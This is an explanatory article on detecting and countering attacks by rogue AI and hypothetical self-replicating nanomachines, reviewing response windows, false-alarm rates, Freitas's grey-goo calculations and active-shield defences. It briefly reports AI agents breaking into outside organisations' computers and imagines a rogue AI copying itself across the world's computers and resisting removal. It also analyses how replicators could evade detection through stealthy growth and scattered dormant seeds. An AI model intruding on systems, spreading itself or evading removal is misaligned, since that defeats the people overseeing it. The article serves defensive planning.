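# Detecting and stopping attacks by hostile AI or nanotechnology while they are under way

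## What does it mean to counter an attack while it is under way?

Countering an attack while it is under way means noticing it, working out what it is, and stopping it before the damage is beyond repair. Hospitals do this with infections, and security teams do it with computer break-ins. The task gets harder when the attacker is a machine that works faster than people can confer. Most of the attention has gone to two kinds of machine, rogue AIs and replicators. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A replicator is a machine that builds copies of itself from materials and energy it finds around it. The feared version is microscopic and would come from molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines atom by atom or molecule by molecule. In 2026, some AI systems broke into the computers of outside organisations.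 No microscopic replicator of this kind exists, so everything written about stopping one rests on calculation.

Response is one layer of defence among several. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), separate it from prevention, which lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts at all, and from resilience, which lets some people survive and rebuild if the response fails. They write the chance that a given risk causes human extinction as a product:

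$p = c \times g \times e$

Here $c$ is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, $g$ the chance that it then gets past the response and becomes a global catastrophe, and $e$ the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any of the three halves the chance of extinction, but some are harder to halve than others. Once a large asteroid has struck, $g$ is close to 1 whatever anyone does, so money does more good when spent on prevention and resilience. Much of the disagreement about hostile AI and nanotechnology is about whether $g$ is also close to 1 for them.

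Recovering from an attack is also a separate job from countering it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats responding to an intrusion and restoring the damaged systems as different functions. At the time of the previous edition, in 2012, organisations usually finished both within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. An organisation can survive a slow recovery, though it is expensive, whereas a slow response gives the attacker time to do more damage.

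### Where the question came from

The debate began when the engineer Drexler warned, in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), that replicators might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days, and that they could prove impossible to stop, "at least if we made no preparation". He proposed preparing an active shield, a system of nanomachines that patrols for hostile ones and disables them. The same chapter treats advanced AI as a parallel threat, which got less notice at the time. Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wide readership with *Why the future doesn't need us*, which argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology endangered the human species. The Register (2000) picked out destructive self-replication as his main concern. Within weeks the nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global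 Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, quantified the danger of global ecophagy, his term for replicators converting the living world into copies of themselves, popularly "grey goo". He concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch it early enough for a defence to work. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Joy's reply that any such defence looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. By 2004 Drexler himself considered runaway replicators a lesser problem than other weapons. Attention has since moved to AI, first through scenarios such as those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 and now through actual intrusions.

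### Which of these attackers exist

A replicator able to live off the natural environment would need five capabilities in one tiny device, according to a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle reproduce. It would have to move around, keep out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals, carry its own blueprints and the computer to read them, break down whatever it found into usable feedstock, and turn that feedstock into new machinery. The Center saw no physical law against such a replicator, but also no chance of one arising by accident, so an attack of this sort would require someone to build one deliberately.

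In 2004, Drexler worried more about non-replicating nanoweapons than about free-living replicators. A factory would make the weapons, and their number would not grow after someone released them. He expected them to be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract investment. Nobody has built such weapons by molecular manufacturing either.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or using the internet, to reach a goal. Agents are in everyday use, and they carried out the intrusions of 2026. The extreme case, in which an AI system has copied itself across the world's computers and resists efforts to remove it, is still hypothetical.

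Armed forces already use limited forms of autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. These weapons are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture and launch, so it is easier to put an upper limit on their number than on the number of copies of a program.

### From detection to action

Any response to these attackers has to get through five steps: detecting, confirming, attributing, deciding and acting.

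Detecting an attack means picking up a sign of it through a sensor, a log or a person. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two ways of doing this on computers. Signature detection looks for behaviour that defenders have already listed as hostile, so it is quick with known attacks but poor with new ones. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual. It can catch a new attack, but a patient attacker may train the system to accept hostile activity as normal. A weapon that nobody has seen before has no signature, so defenders can use only anomaly detection against it.

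Confirming means checking that a sign of an attack is real. Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a user logging in. They note that even an event that looks harmful often needs more analysis before anyone can call it an incident.

Attribution means establishing who or what is responsible for an attack, and the available remedies depend on the answer. A company whose own test agent is the attacker can switch off the machines that run it, but defenders facing a foreign military's weapon do not control the machines behind it. Defenders can sometimes act before they know who is responsible, for instance by disconnecting an infected computer, but they may then stop only part of the attack while its source keeps running. Deciding is the step at which somebody with the authority to act chooses whether to do so.

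Defenders can aim to contain an attack or to eradicate it. Containment stops the attack from spreading further, without necessarily removing what has already spread. Eradication removes every working copy of the attacker. The distinction matters far more for an attacker that copies itself than for an ordinary burglar. If defenders destroy 99.9% of a population that doubles every hour but don't contain the survivors, the population will be back to its old size in about ten hours. Containment without eradication requires a barrier that holds for as long as a single copy survives behind it.

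An attack can also disable the means of stopping it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. Coordinating the response to an intruding AI agent over the network it has entered would be a similar mistake.

### The response window

The response window is the time between the first detection of an attack and the point at which its damage can no longer be prevented. For a threat that grows exponentially it has a simple formula. Let $N_d$ be the size of the threat at detection, $N_c$ the critical size at which it is too late, and $T$ the doubling time, meaning the time the threat takes to double in number or mass. After a time $t$ the threat has grown to $N_d \times 2^{t/T}$. Setting this equal to $N_c$ and solving for $t$ gives the window:

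$W = T \times \log_2(N_c / N_d)$

The response succeeds only if confirming, attributing, deciding and acting together take less time than $W$.

If a threat doubles every hour and defenders notice it at one millionth of its critical size, the window is about 20 hours, because growing a millionfold takes about 20 doublings ($2^{20} \approx 10^6$). A sensor 1,000 times more sensitive would catch the threat about 10 doublings earlier, adding about 10 hours. If the threat doubled every half hour instead, the window would be about 10 hours with the first sensor and 15 with the better one. The table gives the window for some other combinations.

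| Size at detection, as a share of critical size | Doubling time of 1 day | Doubling time of 1 hour | Doubling time of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10 days | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| One millionth | 20 days | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| One billionth | 30 days | 30 hours | 7.5 hours |

(Fifteen minutes is roughly the generation time of the fastest-growing bacteria, the quickest replicators known in nature. Freitas works through an airborne replicator that would leave defenders about three and a half hours.)

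The time defenders have grows only with the logarithm of sensor sensitivity, so each thousandfold improvement adds the same ten doublings. That time is also proportional to the doubling time, so a measure that only slows the spread can help a lot even if it stops nothing. If defenders in the 20-hour example stretch the doubling time from one hour to two after ten hours, the remaining ten hours become twenty.

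Exponential growth is also misleading to watch. Halfway through those 20 hours, the threat is only about a thousandth of its critical size, and half of its growth happens in the final hour. An official who has to approve a drastic measure at hour ten will see a threat that still seems small. Each hour of hesitation doubles the amount that the defenders have to remove, so a response that would have been big enough at hour ten may be far too small at hour fifteen, when the threat is 32 times larger.

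### Attacks that the formula does not fit

The formula assumes steady exponential growth, but several of the attackers above do not grow that way. A drone swarm launched all at once is already at full size when radar first detects it. The ratio in the formula is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the defenders have only the flight time in which to respond. The same goes for nanoweapons that do not replicate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a risk "cascading" if it grows through many moderate steps, like an epidemic, and use "leverage" for damage that jumps in a few large steps, like an attack on a weak point in global infrastructure. Defenders have many chances to interrupt a cascade and few to interrupt leverage, though blocking a single jump can be enough. They classify an AI system that suddenly improves itself as leverage, but allow that it might turn out to be a very fast cascade.

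Growth can also be slower than the formula assumes. Freitas points out that replicators that can multiply only at the edge of the area they occupy would grow polynomially rather than exponentially, and a program that copies itself runs out of computers it can get into. In such cases the formula underestimates the window, which is the safer error for planning. It would overestimate the window if an attacker's doubling time shrank as the attacker grew.

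Concealment is a worse problem than either. In Freitas's analysis, the best strategy for a malicious designer of replicators has two phases. The machines first multiply as stealthily as they can to a chosen number, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. The formula still holds for the building phase if someone can detect it. Otherwise, defenders discover the attack only when the destruction begins. By then the machines have reached the number they need, and in one of his worked examples the destructive phase lasts a single second. He concluded that defenders would have to catch such an attack during the building phase, which would require extensive surveillance beforehand.

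Whether an attack is too fast to counter also depends on how quickly the defenders can respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention sudden price swings on stock markets, where trading algorithms act much faster than a person can react. They add that progress in technology and institutions may speed up responses as well as threats. The obvious way to respond faster is to let a machine act as soon as a sensor raises an alarm, without waiting for a person to decide. Whether that is wise depends largely on how often the sensor is wrong.

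### False alarms

A false alarm is a warning raised when there is no attack. Suppose a monitoring system examines a billion events a day, 100 of them hostile, and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even if it flags all 100 hostile events, any given alarm has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, because hostile events are so rare. Statisticians call the failure to account for this rarity the base-rate fallacy.

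Axelsson ran the same kind of calculation for a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and steel mills suggested to him that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. His figures are old assumptions, but the structure of the problem has not changed, and he expected it to get worse as faster computers produced more records to search.

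Suppose the system reacts to every alarm automatically. If it cuts one computer off the network for ten minutes each time, the 100,000 false alarms waste nearly 700 computer-days of work each day. If it shuts down a data centre or releases defensive machines into the air, a handful of false alarms might do more harm than the attack. When one alarm in a thousand is real, acting on all of them is worthwhile only if acting on a real one prevents about a thousand times as much harm as each reaction causes. Reversible measures that do little harm can meet that condition, so automatically isolating a single machine may make sense where automatically shutting down a national network does not. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* finds that responding to every signal is too costly and responding to none makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

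Waiting helps because it leaves time for a second check. If that check is independent of the first and also wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless events, it cuts the 100,000 false alarms to about ten, and most of the remaining alarms are real. But checks are seldom fully independent, since a harmless oddity that triggers one sensor may well trigger the next. A second check also discards some true alarms. If each check catches 70% of real attacks, the two together confirm only 49 of the 100.

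The same trade-off reduces the benefit of better sensors. A sensor that picks up fainter signs of an attack will usually also pick up more harmless things that resemble them. Freitas lists bacteria, fungal spores and ordinary dust among the false targets in a search for airborne nanomachines. A thousandfold gain in sensitivity adds ten hours to the window, but this helps only if sorting out the extra alarms takes less than ten hours.

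## How fast could self-replicating nanomachines spread, and when would they be noticed?

Drexler's 1986 warning about replicators rests on a calculation of repeated doubling, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce. A machine of about a billion atoms that can place a million atoms a second copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy does the same, there are more than 68 billion machines after ten hours. The calculation leaves out what materials the machines would use, where their energy would come from and how they would travel. Freitas tried to account for these factors in 2000, and his estimates of how long the spread would take range from about two hours to several years.

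### Accident or attack

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that anyone would release such a machine by mistake. That year, in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A factory could rapidly increase its own capacity using tiny fabricators fixed in place, which could not move about, live off natural resources or mutate step by step. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) compared such a factory to a desktop printer. He wrote that nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires, and he called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". In *No gooey nonsense*, Drexler (2008) dismissed popular versions of the scenario as fantasies that had grown out of ideas he had soon abandoned.

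This deals with accidents but not with malice. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, points out that somebody may build a machine even if it is undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary. Phoenix and Drexler evidently saw this too, since they wanted the law to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Freitas compares such a ban to the bans on narcotics and chemical weapons, which a small criminal minority ignores. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military or commercial value in a replicator and only limited value to terrorists. It worried more about blackmailers, and about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses.

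As of 2026 none of these people could build a self-replicating nanomachine, so nobody has measured any of Freitas's inputs on a real one. The laboratory techniques that sound closest are DNA origami, which folds strands of DNA into chosen shapes, and scanning tunnelling microscopy, which can move single atoms on a surface. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, excludes both from that category because neither allows programmable manufacture of large structures. Neither is close to self-replication either, since people have to supply the DNA strands and build and operate the microscope. Bacteria do copy themselves in the wild, but they can digest only certain kinds of matter and need the right temperature and acidity.

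### Two hours with nothing in the way

Freitas starts from the smallest machine that could plausibly do the job. It has two molecular arms of a type Drexler designed, each with 4 million atoms and able to make about a million placements a second. With a simple computer and the other essentials, the machine contains at least 70 million atoms. At one atom per placement, the two arms could assemble a copy in 35 seconds, and Freitas takes about 100 seconds as the minimum. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might bring the time down to one second, but he thinks this is probably unachievable because heat and errors would rise steeply. He says a machine able to digest every kind of living matter could hardly be much simpler than this, so a real one might well be bigger and slower.

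The total mass of the machines then grows as

$M(t) = M_0 \, e^{t/\tau}$

where $M_0$ is the starting mass and $\tau$ the replication time. One machine weighs about $1.7 \times 10^{-18}$ kg. The living world weighs about $5 \times 10^{15}$ kg, and roughly 23% of that is carbon, the main ingredient of the machines, so Freitas caps their final mass at about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ kg. Getting from one machine to that mass means growing by a factor of about $7 \times 10^{32}$. The natural logarithm of this number is 76, so the conversion takes 76 times 100 seconds, or 7,600 seconds. That is a little over two hours.

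In Freitas's formula, the mass grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72) in each replication time of 100 seconds, so it doubles every 69 seconds. Growth this fast requires each finished part of a half-built machine to start working immediately. If machines start working only when complete, the mass doubles every 100 seconds and the conversion takes about three hours.

With growth this fast, even a perfect detector that found the first machine would give defenders only two hours. Freitas's case for optimism depends on factors that would slow the growth.

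### Travel and shortages

Replicators have to travel to reach their food, and Freitas assumes that they drift at about 10 metres per second, a typical wind speed. From a single release site they would need about 26 days to cover the Earth, which he rounds up to 30. The time falls with the square root of the number of sites, because machines from each site have a smaller area to cover. With a hundred evenly spaced sites it is about three days, with 10,000 it is six hours, and with a million it is 40 minutes. Above around 90,000 sites, travel takes less than 7,600 seconds and no longer limits the speed of the attack.

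Chemical shortages might slow replication more. The diamond-like machine parts that Drexler designed contain eight elements, and living matter is short of some of them. Sulphur makes up as much as 8% of these parts by weight but only 0.2% of the human body, which Freitas uses as a stand-in for living things in general. Waiting for enough sulphur could make a machine take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or about three and a half days instead of 7,600 seconds. A shortage of nitrogen could slow replication up to 19-fold. But a designer who knew this would choose different materials, and Freitas expects that careful design could avoid most of the delay from the scarcer elements other than sulphur.

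Burning the whole biosphere would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air, so oxygen would not run out. Ordinary rock contains too little energy to feed anything that grows quickly. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a much simpler replicator that could eat only one uniform, energy-rich material. His example was a replicator that eats tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, and that traffic would spread from road to road. The world's asphalt weighs about 0.6% as much as the biosphere, so such a replicator could do great damage to transport without threatening the biosphere. He suggested regular inspection and decontamination.

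### The waste-heat limit

Drexler estimated that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules of heat in designs that do not make efficiency a priority. At that rate, 50 million tonnes of replicators copying themselves every 100 seconds would give off about $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts, more than a quarter of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs in Freitas's model. Fast replicators would therefore be heating the planet long before they had consumed much of its biomass, since 50 million tonnes is only a thousandth of one per cent of the total.

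Freitas works out how much by balancing the heat coming in against the heat that the Earth radiates into space:

$P_{replicators} + P_{sun} = 4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4$

Here $R$ is the Earth's radius, $\varepsilon$ a measure of how readily its surface emits heat, $\sigma$ a physical constant and $T$ the surface temperature in kelvins. With no replicators, the formula gives 281 K, or about 8°C. An attacker that wants to keep the temperature below some limit, either to avoid notice or to avoid cooking the material its replicators consume, must limit the heat they produce and therefore how fast they build. Once they reach that limit, their total mass grows by the same amount every hour, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

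Freitas calculated the shortest time in which the machines could complete their final doubling, for several temperature limits and energy requirements. The table gives some of his results, converted from seconds.

| Highest average temperature | 0.1 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (about 4°C of warming) | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 20 months |
| 300 K (about 19°C) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
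| 373 K (about 92°C, water boils) | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

His best-known figure comes from the top right-hand entry. He says that an attack held to 4°C of warming, near what he took to be the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, would need about 20 months "to run to completion". But 20 months is his figure for the last cycle. Elsewhere in the paper he says the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the last cycle, which would make it about 40 months.

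The two figures conflict because he counted too much energy in the last cycle. He included the heat from building machines equal in mass to all living things, although by his own account half of those machines already exist when that cycle starts. With half the energy, the last cycle takes about 10 months and the whole phase about 20. Given his other assumptions, 20 months is therefore a reasonable figure for the whole process, and the other figures in the table are also best read as times for the whole process.

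One of those assumptions seems to overstate how much time defenders would have. If only the carbon in living matter ends up as machines, their final mass is 23% of the biomass, and the time falls from 20 months to about four and a half. Freitas's estimate of the heat from burning the whole biosphere, about $10^{23}$ joules, also suggests a shorter time, because it is only a fifth of the heat that the table assumes. He also mentions that the Earth sheds heat less readily than the black surface in his formula. Allowing for this would lengthen the last cycle by about 40%.

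Several months of abnormal heat would be hard to miss. Freitas recommends that geostationary satellites watch the whole surface continuously in infrared and that someone investigate any artificial hot spot that develops quickly. An attacker could try to stay below a stricter limit, but keeping the warming to 0.4°C takes roughly ten times as long as keeping it to 4°C. If the machines worked slowly enough, the living world would regrow faster than they ate it. Freitas puts that threshold somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the biomass a year.

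### Sea floor, sky and bare rock

Replicators could also multiply outside living matter before attacking the biosphere. Freitas examines three such cases and concludes that defenders could detect all of them early, though by very different margins.

Machines on the sea floor, which Freitas calls "gray plankton", could feed on frozen methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, which together contain far more carbon than all living things. Combining the two gases releases only about 0.5 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, while building the machines takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, though they might also bring oxygen down from the surface for more energy. Freitas estimates that instruments could detect a 1°C change in the bottom 100 metres of water. By his formula, about 20,000 tonnes of machines worldwide would cause that change, and they would have used less than a billionth of the available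 carbon.

This is the weakest of his detection estimates. The heat is 0.005 watts per square metre, a tenth of what escapes through the surface from the Earth's interior. His formula also assumes still seawater, but currents would carry much of the heat away. Even if he is right about the threshold, the machines would multiply another billionfold in less than six hours at the 1,000-second replication time he uses here. Direct sampling looks more promising. At 20,000 tonnes, there would be about 20 million machines on each square metre of seabed, roughly as many as there are natural cells of similar size in the lowest millimetre of water.

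Airborne machines, or "gray dust", are more worrying. They would live on sunlight and air, so they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Carbon is scarce in air, which would slow their replication. Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface for their mass, but ultraviolet light would destroy any too small to carry a shield. Freitas settles on a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it graphite shielding, and a replication time of 2,750 seconds. The descendants of a single machine could then darken the sky in two days, if winds spread them quickly enough.

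He assumes that instruments would detect the machines when they covered 1% of the sky. The machines would then have to grow a hundredfold to have enough area to cover all of it, which would take $2{,}750 \times \ln(100)$ seconds, or about three and a half hours. If they were scattered at random, they would overlap, and about 37% of the sunlight would still get through. Growth would then stop being exponential because the machines would shade one another, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

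Better detectors would help, up to a point. Dust monitors in microchip factories can detect about ten particles in a cubic metre of air, and Freitas suggests that more discriminating versions might find the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of full coverage. That would lengthen the three and a half hours to about 14. But at a hundred-millionth of full coverage, each cubic metre of air would hold about five machines, and quiet country air has some 20 million dust particles in the same volume. A monitor would have to pick out one particle in four million, which would make the false-alarm problem severe.

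The replication time of 2,750 seconds may also be too long. Freitas assumed that a machine fails if ultraviolet light breaks even one chemical bond inside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a robust design might survive a thousand or more broken bonds and so could be smaller. Freitas calculated that a machine that survives up to a hundred broken bonds, and needs to copy itself only once, could have a radius of 175 nanometres. At that size, it would replicate in about 1,750 seconds, and the time between 1% and full coverage would fall to a little over two hours.

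Nanomachines that grow on bare rock would be a much less urgent threat. These "gray lichens", made of silicon, aluminium, iron and other common elements, would find plenty of material but would depend on sunlight for energy. Even if they covered all the land and captured 30% of the visible light, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the living world. By then they would have converted the top centimetre of every continent, and soil samples would have revealed them long before.

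### The argument of May 2000

Freitas's paper drew objections within weeks on an email discussion list. The programmer Hal Finney welcomed its numbers but disagreed with its conclusion. Finney (2000) pointed out in *Freitas on Gray Goo* that the 20-month scenario makes sense only for an attacker that hopes to eat the whole biosphere without anyone noticing, which he called absurd. He imagined people ignoring the loss of New York because the global temperature had not yet risen by more than four degrees. An attacker needs to avoid detection only until it is too late to stop the attack.

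He also doubted the assumed energy requirement of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Plants already need less (Freitas's figure for photosynthesis is about 38 per kilogram of carbon), and a designer who wanted to avoid a heat signal would prioritize efficiency. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's seven-month case, which allows 19°C of warming, would take about three weeks. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, with chemical steps that waste almost no energy. Finney also complained that the paper treated detection as the hard part and largely took the defence for granted.

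Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, defended it the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury 2000). He argued that existing sensors could find very small hot spots and that astronomers' detectors were improving fast. If there were grounds for suspicion, governments could launch infrared space telescopes and point them at the Earth. With enough monitoring, he wrote, "we would know the *day*" anyone released hostile replicators. On energy, he replied that very efficient machines would take a long time to develop and would have to work more slowly than plants.

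Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, replied with a harder case, in which an attacker first spends many months scattering dormant replicators around the world as dust, perhaps billions or trillions of them. They would then all start growing at once, regardless of the heat they gave off. By Freitas's figures, the average temperature would not rise by 4°C until they had consumed about a millionth of the biomass. With so many sites, there might be no conspicuous hot spot anywhere before then. After six or seven more doublings, which Finney put at "a matter of minutes", the heat would be enough to boil water. Growth would then slow, but all life would already have been killed.

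He slightly overstated the growth because he worked from rounded figures. Freitas's heat formula gives a 38-fold increase between 4°C of warming and boiling, which is a little over five doublings and takes about six minutes at a replication time of 100 seconds. The formula assumes that the surface warms instantly, which it would not. But if the heat builds up in the living matter where the machines are working, going from 4°C to 92°C of warming still takes about five minutes. Most living things would die well before that point, in under five minutes.

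### Which assumptions decide it

Bradbury was probably right that sensors would detect something. Suppose the machines were giving off enough heat for 4°C of warming and were spread over a billion sites. Each site would hold roughly 10 kilograms of machines and emit about 10 megawatts, like a large fire. There would be one site in every half a square kilometre. With a trillion sites, each would hold about 10 grams and emit about 10 kilowatts.

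But more sensitive heat sensors would add very little warning. If the replication time is 100 seconds, a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects the growth only 11.5 minutes earlier. An attack that starts from a trillion seeds takes a little over an hour from the first copy to boiling, so no heat sensor could give more warning than that. Knowing the day of the release, as Bradbury hoped, would be useful only if the dust had to lie dormant for a long time before copying itself, and heat sensors could not detect it during that time because dormant machines give off no heat.

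Much of the argument was about how much energy replication takes, which matters only if the attacker hides. An attacker who stays under a fixed heat limit could finish in a tenth of the time if replication took a tenth of the energy. The same saving would barely change the warning time for Finney's attacker, who doesn't hide. More efficient machines would have multiplied further by the time the Earth was 4°C warmer, but they would still need to grow 38-fold to bring it to boiling, which would still take six minutes.

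The replication time matters much more. At 1,000 seconds, Drexler's figure for a general manufacturing system, Finney's estimate of six minutes rises to an hour. At 4,100 seconds, Freitas's worst case for a shortage of sulphur, it rises to about four hours. The 100-second figure is a lower bound that Freitas derived from the speed of a hypothetical arm, and it ignores the time a machine would need to find raw material, break it down and sort the pieces. A real replicator might take hours per copy. Bradbury's point about efficiency also helps the defenders, since it suggests that an attacker could not have both the shortest replication time and the lowest energy use.

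Defenders could have weeks or only minutes, depending on how widely the replicators are scattered before they start copying themselves. Replicators released at one site would take most of a month to spread around the world on the wind, and the release site would be scorched long before they finished. Finney's attack avoids this only by adding a scattering phase of many months. By his description, this is by far the longest part of the attack, and so the best time to catch it. But defenders would have to collect and examine samples to find the inert specks among ordinary dust, and infrared satellites would be no help.

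An attacker might also combine the two approaches. The heat limit restricts how fast replicators can build, but not how many can sit idle. If building each kilogram took 100 megajoules and the heat released warmed the Earth by only 0.4°C, a population could reach 1% of the biomass in about two months and then start copying itself at full speed. This resembles Freitas's own two-phase attack. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, made a similar objection. He expected replicators to begin with stealth and dispersal, possibly out of any satellite's line of sight, and concluded that defenders would need sensors and rapid-response equipment across the whole landscape. In reply, Bradbury discussed destroying infected regions with heat, and with nuclear weapons as a last resort. He did not claim that satellites would be enough against machines deliberately designed to evade detection.

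Finney therefore had the stronger argument about heat. Thermal monitoring would give good warning of a replicator that was released in one place, or of one that grew steadily without speeding up, but it would leave only a few minutes to respond if someone had already scattered fast replicators widely. Freitas also recommended directly sampling land, sea and air, the only one of his methods that could find dormant or slow-growing machines. Sampling would have to be under way before anyone had reason to suspect an attack, and the means of destroying the machines would already have to be in place.

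## Could defensive nanomachines stop such an attack in time?

A defence against fast, widely scattered replicators would have to be armed and searching before the attack began. In 1986 Drexler proposed doing this with machines as small and as numerous as the attackers. Nobody can build either these defenders or the replicators they would fight.

### Drexler's active shields

Drexler modelled defensive nanomachines on white blood cells. In passages reproduced in *The Superswarm Option* by the novelist Marlow (2004), he explains that they could fight bacteria and viruses as well as dangerous replicators. Drexler called such a system an active shield to distinguish it from a fixed wall, and he applied the term to any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening". The term is still in use and appears as "Multipolar Active Shields" in the title of *Defend Against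 Physical Threats*, a later chapter from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded.

He gave two reasons for thinking a shield could win. Defenders could use their own replicators to build hardware in overwhelming quantities, and they could use AI systems to design it, which he thought would give them the equivalent of a million-year lead in technology. He accepted that the engineering would be unusually hard, because a shield must cope with anything an intelligent opponent might design. He proposed running both sides of an arms race in the laboratory to look for the minimum a defence needs to win reliably.

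Drexler described a missile defence in space to show how a shield could avoid being a weapon. Rivals have reason to fear an ordinary missile defence, since a system that can destroy attacking missiles can usually destroy a rival's defences too, or stop the rival from building any. Drexler's version would fire automatically, and only at a massive flight of missiles, whichever side had launched them. No general would have day-to-day command of it. It would give each side some protection and threaten neither, as seas and mountain ranges did in earlier wars. He also wanted other countries to be able to verify how the system would behave, and especially what it would not do.

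A nanomachine shield would need a similar rule, simple enough for rivals to check and strict enough to prevent aggression. For example, the shield could attack only machines that copy themselves in the wild. But an attacker who knows such a rule can avoid triggering it, by firing a few missiles at a time or by sending machines that have already stopped copying themselves.

### Building in secret, then destroying

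In the two-phase attack that Freitas calls Build/Destroy, replicators multiply quietly to a chosen number, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. If both sides have equally good technology, he sees three advantages for the defenders during the build phase. First, they can manufacture and position overwhelming numbers of machines in advance and release them at the first sign of trouble. Second, they are more efficient because they only have to fight, while the attackers have to copy themselves and also hide or fight. The third advantage, which he calls leverage, is that breaking a complex machine generally takes less material, energy, time and sophistication than building one, just as a small missile can sink a large ship.

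Freitas writes that once the destruction starts, only preparation remains fully effective. The attackers no longer use resources to copy themselves and have little reason left to hide, so the defenders lose their advantage in efficiency. Leverage now helps the attackers too, because they are also breaking complex things, in their case living cells. Defenders already in position still benefit from being there, but there may be no time to send for more.

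### Search time decides the outcome

Freitas wants the defenders to be factory-made machines that cannot replicate, so that they cannot run out of control. Their number is then fixed while the attackers multiply. He gives a condition for a fixed stock to stop the attackers from increasing:

$M_{defenders} \ge \dfrac{t_{destroy}}{\tau} \times M_{attackers}$

Here $M$ is total mass, $\tau$ is the attackers' replication time, and $t_{destroy}$ is the time one defender needs to find an attacker and permanently disable it. In the simple case where all the machines are the same size, defenders must remove attackers at least as fast as new ones are produced. Each attacker produces one new attacker every $\tau$ seconds, and each defender removes one every $t_{destroy}$ seconds.

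Suppose the attackers copy themselves every 100 seconds. The defenders need only a tenth of the attackers' mass if each defender takes 10 seconds to find and destroy an attacker, but ten times the attackers' mass if each takes 1,000 seconds.

The balance is also unstable. With a destroying time of 10 seconds, one tonne of defenders can just keep ten tonnes of attackers from growing. If the attackers weigh nine tonnes when the defenders arrive, the defenders wipe them out in under four minutes. If they weigh eleven tonnes, they grow to 20 tonnes in the same time and to 110 tonnes in under eight minutes. Left alone, the attackers grow from nine tonnes to eleven in 20 seconds, so a delay that short could decide the result.

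That example keeps the destroying time constant, which favors the defenders. Freitas expects it to be generally much shorter than the replication time. This is plausible for destruction itself, but the destroying time also includes the search for each attacker. That search would take longer as the attackers became rarer, and the defenders would have to find every one to eradicate them.

### Inspecting every living cell

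Freitas's example of an attack on a single human body shows both how much early detection helps and how far it falls short of a cure. He calculates that about $5 \times 10^{12}$ machines, weighing some 40 grams, could kill a person in one second. A milligram of the same machines would take about 60 years. Each machine carries a fixed supply of fuel, and a small force would have to make it last by moving very slowly. (The calculation assumes that death requires the destruction of a tenth of the body. A much smaller injury to a vital organ can kill, so the real margin would be narrower.)

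He imagines finding that milligram with monitors that circulate through the body, each taking 100 seconds to enter and examine a cell. The body has about $10^{14}$ cells, including its resident bacteria. Checking every cell once a day would take about $10^{11}$ monitors, with a combined volume of roughly 0.1 cubic centimetres. A milligram of attackers, spread evenly, would put one attacker in every million cells, and the monitors would find the first in about a millisecond. He expects this to trigger a "massive and immediate" response.

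The defenders would still have to find the remaining attackers. At one attacker per million cells, a single monitor would find one about every three years, and all the monitors together would find about 1,000 a second. Freitas's attackers have finished copying themselves by this point, but if each were still doing so every 100 seconds, they would add a million a second. To keep up, the defenders would need 1,000 times as many machines, or one for every cell in the body. By his figures these would fill about 100 cubic centimetres, which is not impossible, but they would have to reach every part of the body within minutes.

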